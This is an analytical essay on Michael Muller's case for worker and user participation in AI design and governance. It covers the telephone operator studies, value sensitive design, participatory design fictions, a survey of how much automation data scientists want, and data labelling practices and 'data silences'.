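# Michael Muller's argument for worker and user participation in AI ethics and governance

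## Participatory design and the steps of Muller's argument

Michael Muller is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. Over several decades, Muller has argued that the people who use a system, work with it or supply its data should help decide what it does, and has more recently applied that argument to artificial intelligence. Muller trained in psychology and finished a doctorate at Rutgers University in 1983, then worked in industrial research at the telephone research company Bellcore from 1984, at the regional telephone company U S WEST from 1991, briefly at Microsoft, and at IBM Research from 1999 to 2025. Muller now works independently. Most of the argument comes from participatory design, a field whose main conference Muller has helped to run.

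### Participatory design

In participatory design, the people who will use a technology help design it and make decisions about it. The approach began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions worked with researchers to try to shape conditions inside factories, according to *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023), an essay from the US research institute Data & Society. Liao and Muller's *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) traces it to a political movement that wanted workers, along with management, to determine which technologies came into the workplace. This demand went beyond a say over how screens look, because a union with that kind of influence could argue against buying a machine at all.

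In the handbook chapter *Participatory Design*, Muller describes the early projects as experiments by university researchers allied with organised labour. He says that later work added a second reason for participation, the need to combine different kinds of knowledge. Designers do not understand the work and users do not understand the software, so a good system needs knowledge from both groups.

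The chapter's own idea is that participatory design creates a "third space". Muller took the term from the cultural theorist Homi Bhabha, who wrote about colonised people caught between their own culture and the one the colonisers imposed. Bhabha argued that a hybrid culture forms in the border region between the two, where the assumptions of both sides become open to challenge. Muller drew an analogy with software, where developers and users each have their own world of knowledge and practices. Most traditional HCI methods carry information between them in one direction at a time. Analysts take requirements from users, developers deliver a system, and testers collect data on how easily people use it. Few of these methods give developers a chance to be surprised, which for Muller means learning something they didn't know they needed to know.

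A third space belongs to neither the users nor the designers. It might be a workshop, a storytelling session, a game or a rough paper prototype that a user can alter as easily as a programmer can. The location also matters. Muller cites designers of industrial equipment who found that users felt more at ease in their own plant, where they could point to their tools, but took a more general view of their work when they met users from other plants at the designers' offices.

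The analogy is limited because a company's developers and workers usually answer to managers who can overrule both, and neutral ground does not change who approves the product. Muller and Druin come close to conceding this in the later version of the chapter, *Participatory Design*. They open with a warning, adapted from the feminist writer Charlotte Bunch, that it is not enough to "just add users and stir". They also report that the Scandinavian researchers Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng criticised approaches that fit into a company's normal processes, including some that one of the two authors practised. Ehn and Kyng faulted these approaches for assuming harmony where the union projects had started from conflict.

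### The telephone operators

Muller's best evidence that workers know things designers miss comes from U S WEST in the 1990s, where directory assistance operators looked up telephone numbers for callers. The average call took less than half a minute, and telephone companies cared about every tenth of a second because they handled so many calls. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998), an introduction to a journal issue on unnoticed work, describes how telephone companies often defined the job as rote and scripted it second by second. One group of researchers similarly described the operator as a "surrogate user" who works the database on the customer's behalf. Others, who had modelled the work of toll and assistance operators, who help callers place a call, wrote that the job typically involved no problem solving.

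In *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers*, Muller, Carr and colleagues (1995) studied the directory assistance job in two stages. In the first, experts from the company's training organisation and a human factors specialist mapped typical calls with two participatory design techniques. CARD lays out a task as a series of cards, including cards for the operator's goals and strategies, and PICTIVE represents screens with paper and pencil. Muller and colleagues stress that no operators took part in this stage. Representatives of the operators' union, the Communications Workers of America, then checked the results.

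For the second stage, the union recruited ten operators. In autumn 1993 the researchers filmed each operator handling live calls for an hour, had the operators watch their own tapes and explain what they were doing, and analysed fifty calls per operator. Operators did at least one kind of what the researchers called knowledge work on 53 percent of the calls, and more than one kind on 31 percent. Much of this work was helping callers work out what they were asking for. One caller asked for "vialsystics", meaning vital statistics, and the operator asked whether the caller wanted birth records. Another operator asked whether a case was a moving violation, because the answer determined which court's number to look up. Callers volunteered details beyond the standard name and locality on more than half the calls, and the operators' knowledge work was statistically associated with those details.

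At a second office, 700 miles away, eight operators did knowledge work on 41 percent of 410 calls, a somewhat lower share than at the first. The association with volunteered details was not statistically significant there. One of the researchers also sat with a single toll and assistance operator for 128 calls and counted knowledge work on 38 percent of them, but on only 17 percent of the calls that were just about completing a connection. Muller and colleagues suspected that the earlier modellers had studied only calls of that simpler type. If so, the models were roughly accurate for those calls but not for the job as a whole.

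I would not lean hard on the exact percentages.

The researchers drew up the categories themselves, and the first sample was ten people. U S WEST and the union also had a use for the result, because they were already writing "knowledge worker" descriptions for other jobs. The broader finding that a large share of calls involved skilled work is better supported, because it held in two offices with different work practices and equipment.

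Muller (1999) argued in *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators* that other analysts had missed some of the operators' work because of their own perspective, not because the work was inherently invisible. The modelling techniques break a practised task into steps and predict how long it will take, so they suit repetitive work but miss other kinds of work. Muller complained that such techniques "do not let the researcher know that something has been left out" (quoted by Nardi).

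The mistake led to a poor first prototype when the company tried to automate part of the service. Designers had worked from a "canonical call", a standard version of the conversation that hid how much real calls varied. Muller and colleagues used CARD to redesign the prototype, changing the pace of the dialogue and how it was divided between the machine and the operator. Nardi reports that the new version did measurably better on customer acceptance, operator acceptance and time per inquiry, and that management acted on the research. The research changed the design of the automation but did not stop it, and one of the gains was the saving in work time that the company had wanted from the start.

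### Whose values

While the operator studies deal with what people know, another strand of Muller's work deals with what they value. It starts from value sensitive design, a method Batya Friedman introduced in the 1990s, which asks designers to identify the human values a technology affects and to design for them. The method combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual investigations identify which values are at stake and whose they are, empirical ones study how people understand and rank those values, and technical ones examine which features support or hinder them. Designers have to consider both direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. With security cameras in a block of flats, the guard at the monitor is a direct stakeholder and a visitor crossing the lobby is an indirect one.

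Friedman and Peter Kahn published a list of twelve values for designers to consider, including welfare, ownership, privacy and autonomy, and Friedman's group held that some values are universal even if cultures express them differently. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) thought this claim was too strong. Alan Borning had himself written a standard account of value sensitive design with Friedman and Kahn six years earlier. Borning and Muller pointed out that people who believe in universal values have sometimes gone on to believe that their own group is the keeper of those values and should impose them on others. They also noted that the suggested values came from Western, upper-middle-class academics. Liao and Muller later summarised the criticism as one of bias towards "western, liberal and civic values".

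Borning and Muller wanted the method to take no official position on relativism, so that each project could defend its own. They accepted lists of values as prompts, provided it was clear who had written them. They asked researchers to be open about their own backgrounds and to let participants speak in their own words in publications. They also recommended that projects consider committing explicitly to designing with stakeholders and sharing power with them. Friedman and her collaborators have since moved some way in this direction. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists "Accounting for Power" first.

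There is an objection from the opposite direction, which seems to me the harder one to answer.

Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design has no way to tell genuine moral values from preferences and whims. Wider participation does not provide a way to do this. A workshop can establish what its participants want, but if they want something unfair to people who did not take part, somebody still has to say so, and Borning and Muller leave each project to decide on what grounds.

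Their paper also draws on feminist thought, which Muller returns to in his later work on AI. Feminist HCI, for which Shaowen Bardzell set out an agenda in 2010, applies feminist theory to the design of technology. Standpoint theory, associated with the philosopher Sandra Harding, holds that what people can know depends partly on their social position, so an inquiry should include the views of people at the margins. In the telephone study, for example, operators could see skill in the job that managers could not see from their position, although Muller analysed the study in other terms. The theory gives a reason to expect that an inquiry without people at the margins will have gaps that the remaining participants will find hard to notice, though it does not imply that those at the margins are always right.

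### The argument in steps

No single paper of Muller's states the whole argument. Pieced together from several, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Design choices carry values, and so favour some people's values over others'.
2. Workers and other affected people know things that designers do not.
3. They also bear the consequences, which gives them a moral claim to a say.
4. So they should share in the decisions, and being studied is not enough.

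The first step rests on value sensitive design and on Muller's papers with Borning and with Liao. Shilton (2018), in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, reviews researchers' disputes over whether values belong to people, to features of a technology or to the way people use it, and over how much influence designers have. The argument needs only the modest claim that design is one of several things that determine whose interests a system serves.

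The second and third steps appear in the third-space chapter, where Muller favors combining perspectives because complex problems need several kinds of expertise and because the workplace democracy tradition requires that all interested parties have a voice. He attributes the second reason to the tradition and does not argue for it at length. The explicit appeal to bearing the consequences is a reconstruction, similar to the idea of an indirect stakeholder.

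These claims need different evidence. The claim from knowledge is an empirical prediction that designers who leave workers out will make mistakes that workers could have prevented, as happened with the failed prototype at U S WEST. The claim from fairness would still hold even if the workers had nothing to teach anyone. It depends on a moral premise and on facts about who gains, who loses and who currently decides, so measurements of call times are not evidence for or against it.

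The two claims can also lead to different choices about who takes part and for how long. A company that only wants knowledge should invite its most experienced operators, and can stop consulting them once it has learned what it needs. Fairness would also require including people with little expertise and a lot to lose, who would be entitled to take part for as long as the system affected them.

Most of the disagreement is over the fourth step, because workers' knowledge alone does not establish it. If careful observers can learn what workers know, studying workers may be enough. The telephone research is awkward for Muller here, since in its first stage the researchers found many kinds of skilled work with no operators in the room. A defender can reply that the operators' comments on their own tapes caught things an observer would have missed, which is plausible, but the study did not test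 it. The closest comparison is the second office, where there were no tapes to comment on and the researchers counted less knowledge work. But the operators were different too, and the researchers had to score calls as they happened, which they thought might have hidden the subtler cases.

So the demand for shared decisions rests mainly on fairness, and people can accept the moral premise without accepting the conclusion. Someone who bears the consequences of a system might have a claim to compensation, legal protection or a union that bargains on their behalf, and none of those requires taking part in design. Muller and Druin also record doubts from within design. Some professional designers point out that they have expertise of their own, and one researcher proposed that users do best as "peripheral designers" who work on assigned problems and leave the whole system to others. The usual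 reply is that people in lesser roles are easy to ignore. Data & Society makes a similar point, noting that companies mostly consult people about whether a product is easy to use, seldom about whether it fits their values, and that consultation can give people symbolic power instead of real power.

There is also a gap between design and governance. The Scandinavian unions wanted a say in whether a technology entered the workplace, which is already a question of governance on the scale of a firm. If bearing the consequences justifies a voice in that decision, it seems to justify one in a company's AI policy or a regulator's rules too. But this extension is only implicit in the argument, and the papers on telephone operators, the third space and value sensitive design do not work out who would represent whom, or what should happen when the people affected disagree.

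## Asking future users and data scientists what AI should do

Telephone operators could show researchers a job they already did, but nobody has yet lived with a robot nanny, so people's opinions about one may be vague or borrowed from films. To draw those opinions out, Liao and Muller proposed participatory design fictions, in which participants complete deliberately unfinished stories about a future technology. They tried the method in 2017 and posted their paper in 2019.

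### Two routes to machine values

Liao and Muller begin with two ways of giving a machine values. In the top-down approach, programmers write the values in as rules, constraints or rankings of outcomes, usually taken from an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. In the bottom-up approach, the system learns values from what people do. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. This is a formula for scoring outcomes that would explain that behaviour. Other researchers ask large numbers of people what they would choose in dilemmas presented as stories. The best known is the trolley problem, where someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.

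Both approaches have trouble with particular cases. Utilitarianism does not settle which language a robot should speak to a baby, and even people in the same setting disagree about such questions. Learning from behaviour takes a lot of data, and answers from one situation may not apply in another. Liao and Muller cite a survey in which the trolley problem became more complicated when a self-driving car replaced the human at the lever. They argue that until researchers have a complete picture of human activity, developers still need to study the values of the people a system will affect, including those who never use it.

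### The nanny robot and the apple orchard

The paper describes four ways to use stories for this. First, researchers can present a story as a probe and ask which values the technology in it supports or hinders, as one team did in focus groups on robots for elderly care. Second, they can use theatre. Augusto Boal's Theatre of the Oppressed staged short street dramas about power and encouraged passers-by to change the ending, and participatory designers have used similar methods to criticise a proposed product. Third, participants can write part of the story themselves, for instance by deciding what a character facing a hard choice should do. Finally, a group can create stories together, with people building on each other's contributions. Liao and Muller's examples include photo stories that Chinese village women made about their lives in the hope of influencing policymakers.

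Their own case study mostly used the third approach. In "The Nanny Bot", two parents are returning to full-time work after leave with their baby, Ariel. They need childcare for an extra hour or two at the end of the day, so they visit the Bot Store website to order a robot. They copy the settings their close friends chose and begin to adjust them, looking at personality, skin colour and gender. The story breaks off here for the participant to continue. In a fixed last paragraph, the parents accept their friends' settings for everything else and look forward to the robot's arrival.

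Liao and Muller chose shopping because it is familiar and forces people to spell out what they want. They included the friends' settings so that participants would compare their own values with other people's. Six volunteers took part in interviews and writing tasks, and the researchers also ran a short group workshop at the 2017 meeting of the Human Computer Interaction Consortium. Interviews brought out the reasons for a choice better, while people who wrote spent longer on what happened afterwards.

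The researchers analysed the responses with grounded theory, a method in which analysts label passages by hand and build categories from the labels. They found some values already in the value sensitive design literature, including accountability (the robot should be punctual and never have accidents), trust and identity. Others were specific to childcare, such as family tradition, including language and habits, and the child's social development. Participants disagreed widely about how much autonomy the robot should have and how much privacy they required.

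Liao and Muller designed the workshop to avoid that kind of disagreement. They expected a group to struggle to agree on one robot, so they asked it to invent the features the shop would offer. The shop could offer every option, so nobody had to compromise. That works for a consumer product that each family configures for itself, but not for a system that a whole workplace has to share.

Participants also have no say in the biggest question, whether to buy the robot, because the parents in the story buy it whatever the participant writes in the gap. The Scandinavian unions had wanted to share in that kind of decision.

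Participants did challenge the premise of another story, about how the owner of an apple orchard should choose between robot pickers and migrant workers. One suggestion was to employ people for the most expensive varieties and use robots for the rest. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for open-ended questions, since a survey offering only the two options could not have recorded it. However, some pickers would still lose their jobs under this compromise, and the paper does not report asking any migrant workers what they thought of it.

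### From stories to reward functions

Liao and Muller wanted the stories to feed into AI systems and suggested three ways to do it, none of which they built in the paper. The simplest is for analysts to turn the values they find in the stories into constraints or preference rankings. Developers could also use open stories to write narrower scenarios, then collect enough decisions on those for a system to learn from. The third is to translate an agent's actions, or even the reward function it has learned, back into a story so that people can object.

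A toy example, which is not in the paper, shows what the translation involves. A reward function for the nanny robot might be

R = w₁ × punctuality + w₂ × safety + w₃ × family language + w₄ × privacy

where each w is a weight for how much that value counts. Somebody has to choose the weights. With a weighted sum, enough punctuality can make up for a small loss of safety, which is hardly what a parent means by "never have accidents", so safety would probably have to be a constraint instead. If one family cares a lot about privacy and another barely at all, averaging their weights may produce a robot that suits neither.

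The formula also leaves out people's reasons, so it gives no clue about when a preference should stop applying. A dataset that recorded only votes for robots or workers would omit the orchard answer. Liao and Muller recognized part of this problem. They wrote that the responses were so individual that it would be hard to discover values from them automatically, and they recommended starting without a fixed list of values.

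Still, leaving the stories as stories has a drawback too, because a workshop report doesn't limit what a robot can do. People can at least inspect and test an explicit constraint. Translating the stories into constraints seems most defensible where participants broadly agree and the rule is simple, and least defensible for autonomy and privacy, where participants disagreed most.

### Data scientists on automating their own work

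In 2020 Muller and colleagues at IBM asked a more immediate version of the question, about automated machine learning (AutoML). Software companies were selling AutoML tools, which take over parts of building a predictive model. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who did that work. Muller was the seventh of eight authors, so the paper's conclusions are not simply his.

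The researchers posted the survey in five data science chat channels at a multinational IT company during May 2020 and passed it on to teammates and friends there. About 2,000 employees read the channels. Of 239 people who responded, 217 had worked on a data science project, and 75 of those finished every part. Respondents picked the stages of a project they had worked on, out of ten that ran from gathering requirements to making decisions with the finished model. For each stage they gave the level of automation they currently used and the level they would prefer in future:

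- **L0:** a person does the task.
- **L1:** the software offers automated functions, and a person chooses the method and settings.
- **L2:** the software proposes what to do, and a person approves or changes it first.
- **L3:** the software acts and reports, and a person can step in at any time.
- **L4:** the software decides and acts with no person involved.

Most respondents were at L0 and wanted a good deal more automation. On average across the stages, 42 percent preferred L2, 22 percent L3 and 14 percent L4. They most wanted automation for building models, deploying them and feature engineering (turning raw data into the variables a model uses). Respondents in every role wanted requirements gathering to stay fairly manual. They also wanted explanations from the software, above all of its confidence level.

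Wang and colleagues overstated their case when they concluded that users' needs gave no rationale for automating the whole process. Full automation was a minority preference, but it was operations engineers' leading choice for deployment, and domain experts and non-technical staff generally wanted more automation than data scientists did. A data scientist might see L2 as a sensible safeguard, while a domain expert might see it as a reason they have to keep waiting for a data scientist. The survey recorded both preferences but provided no way to decide between them. It also did not collect respondents' reasons, so its results cannot be used to separate concern about quality from concern about jobs.

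The sample has other weaknesses. Respondents volunteered, all worked for one company, and many dropped out before the end. The survey grouped data labellers with designers, salespeople and consultants as "non-technical supporting", so it doesn't show what labellers in particular wanted. It also didn't cover people who might be denied a loan because of a finished model.

### What has changed since 2020

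Wang and colleagues expected fully automated data science to remain out of reach for years, if not decades. Much of the technical work has since been automated. MLE-Bench tests AI agents on 75 past contests from the data science competition website Kaggle. In the original evaluation, the best agent earned a medal in 16.9 percent of them, according to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026). The agent in *EurekAgent* (2026) won medals in six of seven, but its developers selected those seven, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The best agent in *DSAgentBench* (2026) succeeded 56.7 percent of the time on 275 longer tasks that require moving between notebooks, databases and other tools, using a model that newer ones have surpassed.

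The job has also changed. In *Data Science in the Age of AI*, Linacre (2026), a data scientist for more than a decade, reports having written barely a line of code in the past year. Linacre now breaks problems into tasks for AI agents, sets up ways to check the results, and hands over larger tasks when the checks are stronger. This is close to L3, which only about a fifth of the answers favoured in 2020.

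The early stages have been slower to change. In *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, Clark gave agents 24 hours on past contests with no expert guidance, and they quickly produced respectable entries. But people had already picked the problems, gathered the data and chosen how to score the results. In *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 systems and found that most concentrated on analysis and modelling and neglected business understanding, deployment and monitoring. This pattern matches the 2020 answers on requirements but not on deployment, which respondents had most wanted to automate. Developers seem to have automated what was easiest to automate and test, whether or not workers had asked for it.

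A larger survey found a similar mismatch. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks, prompting them to think about job loss and enjoyment before they answered. Workers were positive about automating 46.1 percent of the tasks. The researchers also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products addressed, and 41 percent of the matches involved tasks workers had little wish to automate.

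People still want to stay involved now that AI tools are stronger than they were in 2020. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about AI agents in work and daily life, and many were happy for an agent to do most of a task if they kept oversight or the final say. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. Experience may make people more comfortable with delegating, or people who like delegating may try it first. If experience is the cause, the 2020 answers partly reflected how little automation the respondents had used, and a company that wanted to respect its workers' preferences would have to keep asking about them.

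### Design fictions after 2019

Unfinished stories are now a fairly common research tool. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes workshops in which members of the public completed a story about waking to find that something extraordinary or awful had happened with an AI agent. Researchers have also addressed power differences among participants more directly. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), managers and workers met for two-hour sessions on AI "clones" that would stand in for a manager. Everyone had a set turn to speak, in rotating order, and facilitators encouraged workers to challenge managers' proposals. Because the system was imaginary, no manager had to give up a real decision.

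Researchers also know more about how the set-up affects the answers. *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies* (Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo, 2026) reviewed 32 studies that used imagined futures to discuss ethics. Studies built around scenarios more often brought out values and broad implications, while those built around objects, such as mock-ups of future products, tended to bring out specific risks. Participants who created the future themselves usually identified the ethical issues too, but when researchers created it, they usually drew the conclusions themselves afterwards.

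One result from the review by Mauri and colleagues is awkward for Liao and Muller. The nanny story resembles one of the review's four types of process, in which researchers supply an opening and participants build on it. No study of that type reported values as its outcome, though some studies of each other type did. This may be chance, since only a handful of studies were of that type, or it may reflect how the studies labelled their findings, since the review relied on their own descriptions. The review classifies outcomes by the kind of ethical reflection they contain, and does not track whether any of the 32 exercises changed a product.

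## The people who label and clean the data

The AutoML survey revealed little about data labellers, although they produce much of what a model learns from. Muller has studied labelling and the data cleaning around it in a series of papers since 2019. The early papers describe the decisions people make about data. In the later ones, Muller argues that whoever uses the data next should be able to see those decisions. The people in the early studies were mostly professionals and experts, whose position is quite different from that of outsourced annotators who label data to a client's instructions.

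### How people make data

In the 2019 study, Muller, Ingrid Lange and colleagues interviewed 21 data science professionals. They sorted what these people did with data into five kinds, from the least human intervention to the most:

1. Discovery, where people find data and take them as given.
2. Capture, where they choose what to collect and how.
3. Curation, where they clean the data and select from them.
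4. Design, where they reshape the data to suit the analysis, for instance by combining two columns into a new one.
5. Creation, where they make data that did not exist before, such as labels.

People make choices even at the low end of this scale. A team may switch from surveys to mobile phone records because the records are cheaper, which slightly changes what the project measures. Several people usually share these choices. Zhang, Muller and Wang (2020) surveyed 183 data science workers for *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* and found that their teams were extremely collaborative, but that how they documented their work varied with their tools.

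Many AI systems learn from examples that come with an answer attached, such as a scan marked "tumour". Developers call these answers ground truth, and they train and judge the system as if the answers were correct. Researchers had often studied crowdworkers, who label records online for small payments. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) instead examined how ground truth is created in teams that needed domain experts to do the labelling. Their qualitative study drew its categories from the teams' experiences and working practices.

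The teams followed three patterns. In principled design, a team fixes the labels in advance and keeps to them. In iterative design, it expects to revise them. In improvisational design, the labels or the procedure change suddenly and without a plan, sometimes because a client adds a requirement after the team has labelled everything. Suppose a team is sorting customer complaints into "billing" and "technical", and gets one about a software fault that caused a wrong bill. A principled team would use its rules to choose one of the two categories. An iterative team might add a third category and go back over the earlier complaints. The two teams would then have different ground truths for the same complaints.

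The study does not establish how common each pattern is or which one gives better labels, but its central point has held up well. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction. In their example, a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types was 74 percent accurate. Investigators then grouped the same pixels into five broader classes, and a new model reached 92 percent. Which set of labels is better depends on what mission planners need to know before they land a rover. Language models raise the same issue. OpenAI's researchers used 40 contractors when they trained a version of GPT-3 on human preferences, and warned that this group did not represent everyone the model would affect.

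The claim is that people chose the categories, the evidence and the experts, and could have chosen differently. Some labels are still better than others, and a doctor can be wrong about whether a scan shows a tumour, however the team settled on its categories. The geographer Joni Seager had observed that "what gets counted counts". In *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, a summary of this line of research, Muller adds that who does the counting also matters.

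### Silences and the forgettance stack

Much research on unfair AI deals with datasets that were already skewed when developers received them. Muller and Strohmayer (2022), in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences*, call this skew extrinsic bias. They focus more on intrinsic bias, which people add while preparing the data, usually with good intentions and through decisions that look like common sense.

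They describe what goes missing as a data silence, an idea borrowed from the artist Mimi Onuoha, who used it for a blank spot in a place otherwise full of data. They extend it to information that people lose or hide while working with data, and sort more than a dozen types collected from other writers into three groups.

"Modest silences" involve no bad intent. For example, some databases accept only basic English characters, so they cannot record certain Indigenous names. An analyst may well ignore one record in a thousand that fails to load, but such records often fail for the same reason and may describe the same kind of person. "Silence as force" is more deliberate. The main example is the suppression of evidence about residential schools, where authorities in former British colonies sent Indigenous children taken from their parents. "Ambivalent silences" can protect people or harm them.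 One Afghan translator burned the papers that proved he had worked for the United States, because the Taliban were looking for such people, but he might have needed them to get a visa.

The groups depend heavily on intention, which is hard to infer from a dataset. In *Data Silences* (2024), Muller rearranged the types into four groups and moved databases that reject unexpected entries from the mostly innocent group to the repressive one. The same form field could belong in either group, depending on whether its designer had thought about who would not fit.

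The "forgettance stack" is Muller and Strohmayer's account of how silences build up in a machine-learning project. A team plans what to measure, chooses its data, cleans them, removes unwanted records, builds new variables, adds labels, and then trains and deploys a model. People at each stage tend to treat what they receive as finished, so the choices made at earlier stages go unnoticed.

Suppose one worker fills in missing incomes with the average. A colleague who later removes extreme values cannot tell these guesses from reported incomes. The colleague keeps the guesses because they are average, but removes some real, very low incomes. Muller and Strohmayer warn that a rule like this could remove most of the disabled people in a dataset without anyone noticing. Labelling can lose information in a similar way. If five labellers agree on one record and split three to two on another, the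 dataset usually stores a single answer for each, and the model treats both answers as equally certain.

Programmers also hide complexity by putting complicated code into a function that others can use without reading it, but other programmers can usually still read the code. Muller and Strohmayer argue that forgetting in data science, by contrast, is mostly irreversible in practice, because nobody kept the original values or wrote down what happened to them.

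Their paper is an essay that draws on earlier research, so it explains how knowledge can get lost but doesn't measure how often this happens or how much harm it does. Zajac (2022) also describes choices made before labelling as often invisible by the time a problem appears. Högberg and colleagues cite a case in which undocumented processing had made a public set of MRI scans artificially easy to work with, and a model's performance fell by 47 percent on newly collected scans. The effect is large, but this is one case, and researchers presumably chose to study it because something had gone wrong.

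### One work history, three scores

Muller and Strohmayer's most useful example is a variable for work history, which an analyst might calculate as weeks employed divided by weeks lived. They give no figures, but suppose a 22-year-old worked for 104 weeks during a two-year college course and has been unemployed for the 104 weeks since. The score depends on which weeks the analyst decides to count.

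| Weeks that count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 104 ÷ 1,144 | 9% |
| Since age 18 | 104 ÷ 208 | 50% |
| Since age 18, leaving out college | 0 ÷ 104 | 0% |

The first version penalises people for being young. Somebody who has worked for exactly half of their adult life gets a score of

½ × (age − 18) ÷ age

which comes to 9 percent at age 22 and 33 percent at age 52. The last version removes the college years on the assumption that students do not have jobs. Muller and Strohmayer call this an upper-class assumption, and here it wipes out the applicant's entire work history.

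A model that also has each person's age might learn to correct for the first problem, but it could not correct for the last one, because the student jobs are no longer in the data. If a bank then used the score to decide on loans, its modellers might see only a column called "percent employed", with no sign that anyone had made a choice about students.

Somebody who had worked their way through college would probably have spotted the mistake at once. This supports the claim that affected people know things designers miss, although a colleague from a similar background might also have caught it, even if applicants had no formal role.

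### Keeping a record

Muller and Strohmayer propose two tools. One is a change history attached to the dataset. It includes the reason for each change where appropriate, and an automatic signature from whoever made the change if that is safe. The other keeps a running count of the people an analyst is excluding. The analyst picks sensitive attributes in advance, such as race or home ownership, and can ask for a warning when exclusions pass a chosen limit. In 2024, Muller asked for something broader. He wanted software that can recover earlier versions of a dataset, along with notes on who changed what, when and why, and any remaining doubts. He also wanted a way for colleagues to search and pool this knowledge.

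These tools would help with the work-history score, since anyone could look up the formula and question it. They would help less with a silence that nobody expected, because the running count covers only the attributes an analyst thought to list. And if the database allows only two genders, the count can't show any others.

People also have to write the notes. Many data scientists use Jupyter notebooks, which let them put explanations next to their code, but Muller and Strohmayer cite an analysis of a million notebooks that found such explanations relatively scarce. Software can log changes automatically, but it can't easily record the reasons for them. According to Högberg and colleagues, as of 2026 machine learning still had no standard way to document the limits of a ground truth.

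An employer that timed its staff as closely as the telephone companies did could also use a log of time-stamped edits to monitor how fast they work. Muller and Strohmayer anticipated this and wanted "transparency but not surveillance". Workers would be able to revisit their own changes, while managers and colleagues would see only that somebody had made one. In a team of three, colleagues may still be able to guess who it was. The safeguard also conflicts with accountability, because an investigator who wants to know why an analyst left out the college years may need to ask the analyst. The 2024 list includes the name of whoever made each change and does not repeat the safeguard, even though Muller warns in the same paper about a "panoptic silence", in which constant surveillance stops people from speaking.

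The people described in the data may have their own reasons to avoid being recorded. The United States census has traditionally kept its data from law enforcement so that people without immigration papers could answer safely. Muller calls such protection "silence as care". Making everything visible therefore cannot be the goal, and someone has to decide which silences to keep.

That decision is probably the best argument for participation in these papers, because the people at risk often know better than an analyst what would endanger them. Muller and Strohmayer come close to making this argument. When others claim a consensus that certain things are best forgotten, they draw on standpoint theory to ask who belongs to that consensus. They also cite other researchers' proposal to bring affected people into the planning of data science projects, but their own tools are for the people who already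 handle the data.

A company could accept everything in the data papers without meeting the demand for shared decisions. It could keep excellent records and leave every decision with the people who already make it. A good record might let a rejected loan applicant's lawyer find out who chose the formula and why, which would be a real gain, but the applicant would still have had no vote on it.

### Outsourced data workers

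A record's usefulness also depends on who writes it. A domain expert on a salaried team who thinks a label makes no sense can often tell the people who defined it. An outsourced annotator usually gets the labels from a client, through a manager or a website, and may lose pay for departing from the instructions.

*Documenting Data Production Processes*, a 2022 study by Milagros Miceli and colleagues, is the closest comparison to Muller's work. The researchers collaborated with data workers at two companies, in Bulgaria and Argentina, that collect and label data for outside clients. Over two and a half years they conducted 33 interviews, ran five co-design workshops and developed documentation prototypes. They argued for documenting how people produce data as well as what the finished dataset contains, and for designing the documents around the needs of data workers.

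Muller and Strohmayer's change history mainly serves analysts and whoever uses the data next. An annotator may care more about what the labels are for and how to question an instruction, which a list of past edits would not explain. Miceli and colleagues also gave workers a part in designing the record, which goes further than recording what workers do. But better documentation does not by itself change who writes the instructions or sets the pay.

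*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) focuses on the instructions clients give data workers, and includes interviews with 43 workers at an outsourcing company in Argentina and on three platforms in Venezuela. The study found that these instructions brought the client's view of the world into the data, and that workers who depended on the income tended to comply. This would mean that some of the bias developers blame on careless annotators comes from clients. The study also suggests that the improvisation Muller saw in expert teams is partly a privilege, because although experts and data workers both have to cope when a client changes the rules, experts have more chance to argue.

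Rothschild (2025), in *Safe from the Start*, goes further and argues that data workers should act as auditors, because they see individual records that model developers rarely look at. Rothschild did fieldwork at DataWorks, a work-training programme that also provides data services. In one example, crowdworkers labelling pictures for ImageNet, an influential dataset, had to choose from a list of labels that included offensive and pornographic terms. Rothschild asks whether they could have warned the designers. Nobody knows how many of them noticed the problem, so a missed opportunity is plausible but unproven.

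Rothschild also built Datum Fieldnotes, a spreadsheet add-on much like the tool Muller and Strohmayer had proposed. It logs changes to each cell and lets workers attach notes. But a note about an offensive label does little if the client never reads it or the annotator fears losing the job for writing it. Rothschild thinks clients would be unlikely to accept workers' concerns under current arrangements, and so argues that workers need a workplace that encourages them to speak up.

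Some recent projects have given participants more control. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes feminist annotation workshops that began in December 2024, first with three languages together and then in single-language groups. Participants then labelled in their own time over a longer period. The organisers designed the first workshop for discussion rather than a high volume of labels, and used feedback from each stage to redesign the next. Few commercial clients would pay for labelling done this way, because they usually outsource to avoid a slow, changing process.

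The workers in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) also shared control of the money. ACMU, a union of African content moderators, and the data rights group PersonalData.IO agreed on a budget and met weekly between August 2024 and March 2025. They mapped the industry by pooling what members knew about its companies, then wrote a questionnaire for data workers, adjusting the wage brackets to match local salaries. Together they also wrote the consent form and the plan for handling the data. This is much closer to the shared decisions Muller's argument calls for than any change history, but the decisions were about research into data work, and the companies on the map had no obligation to act on the research.

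## Participatory AI and the charge of participation-washing

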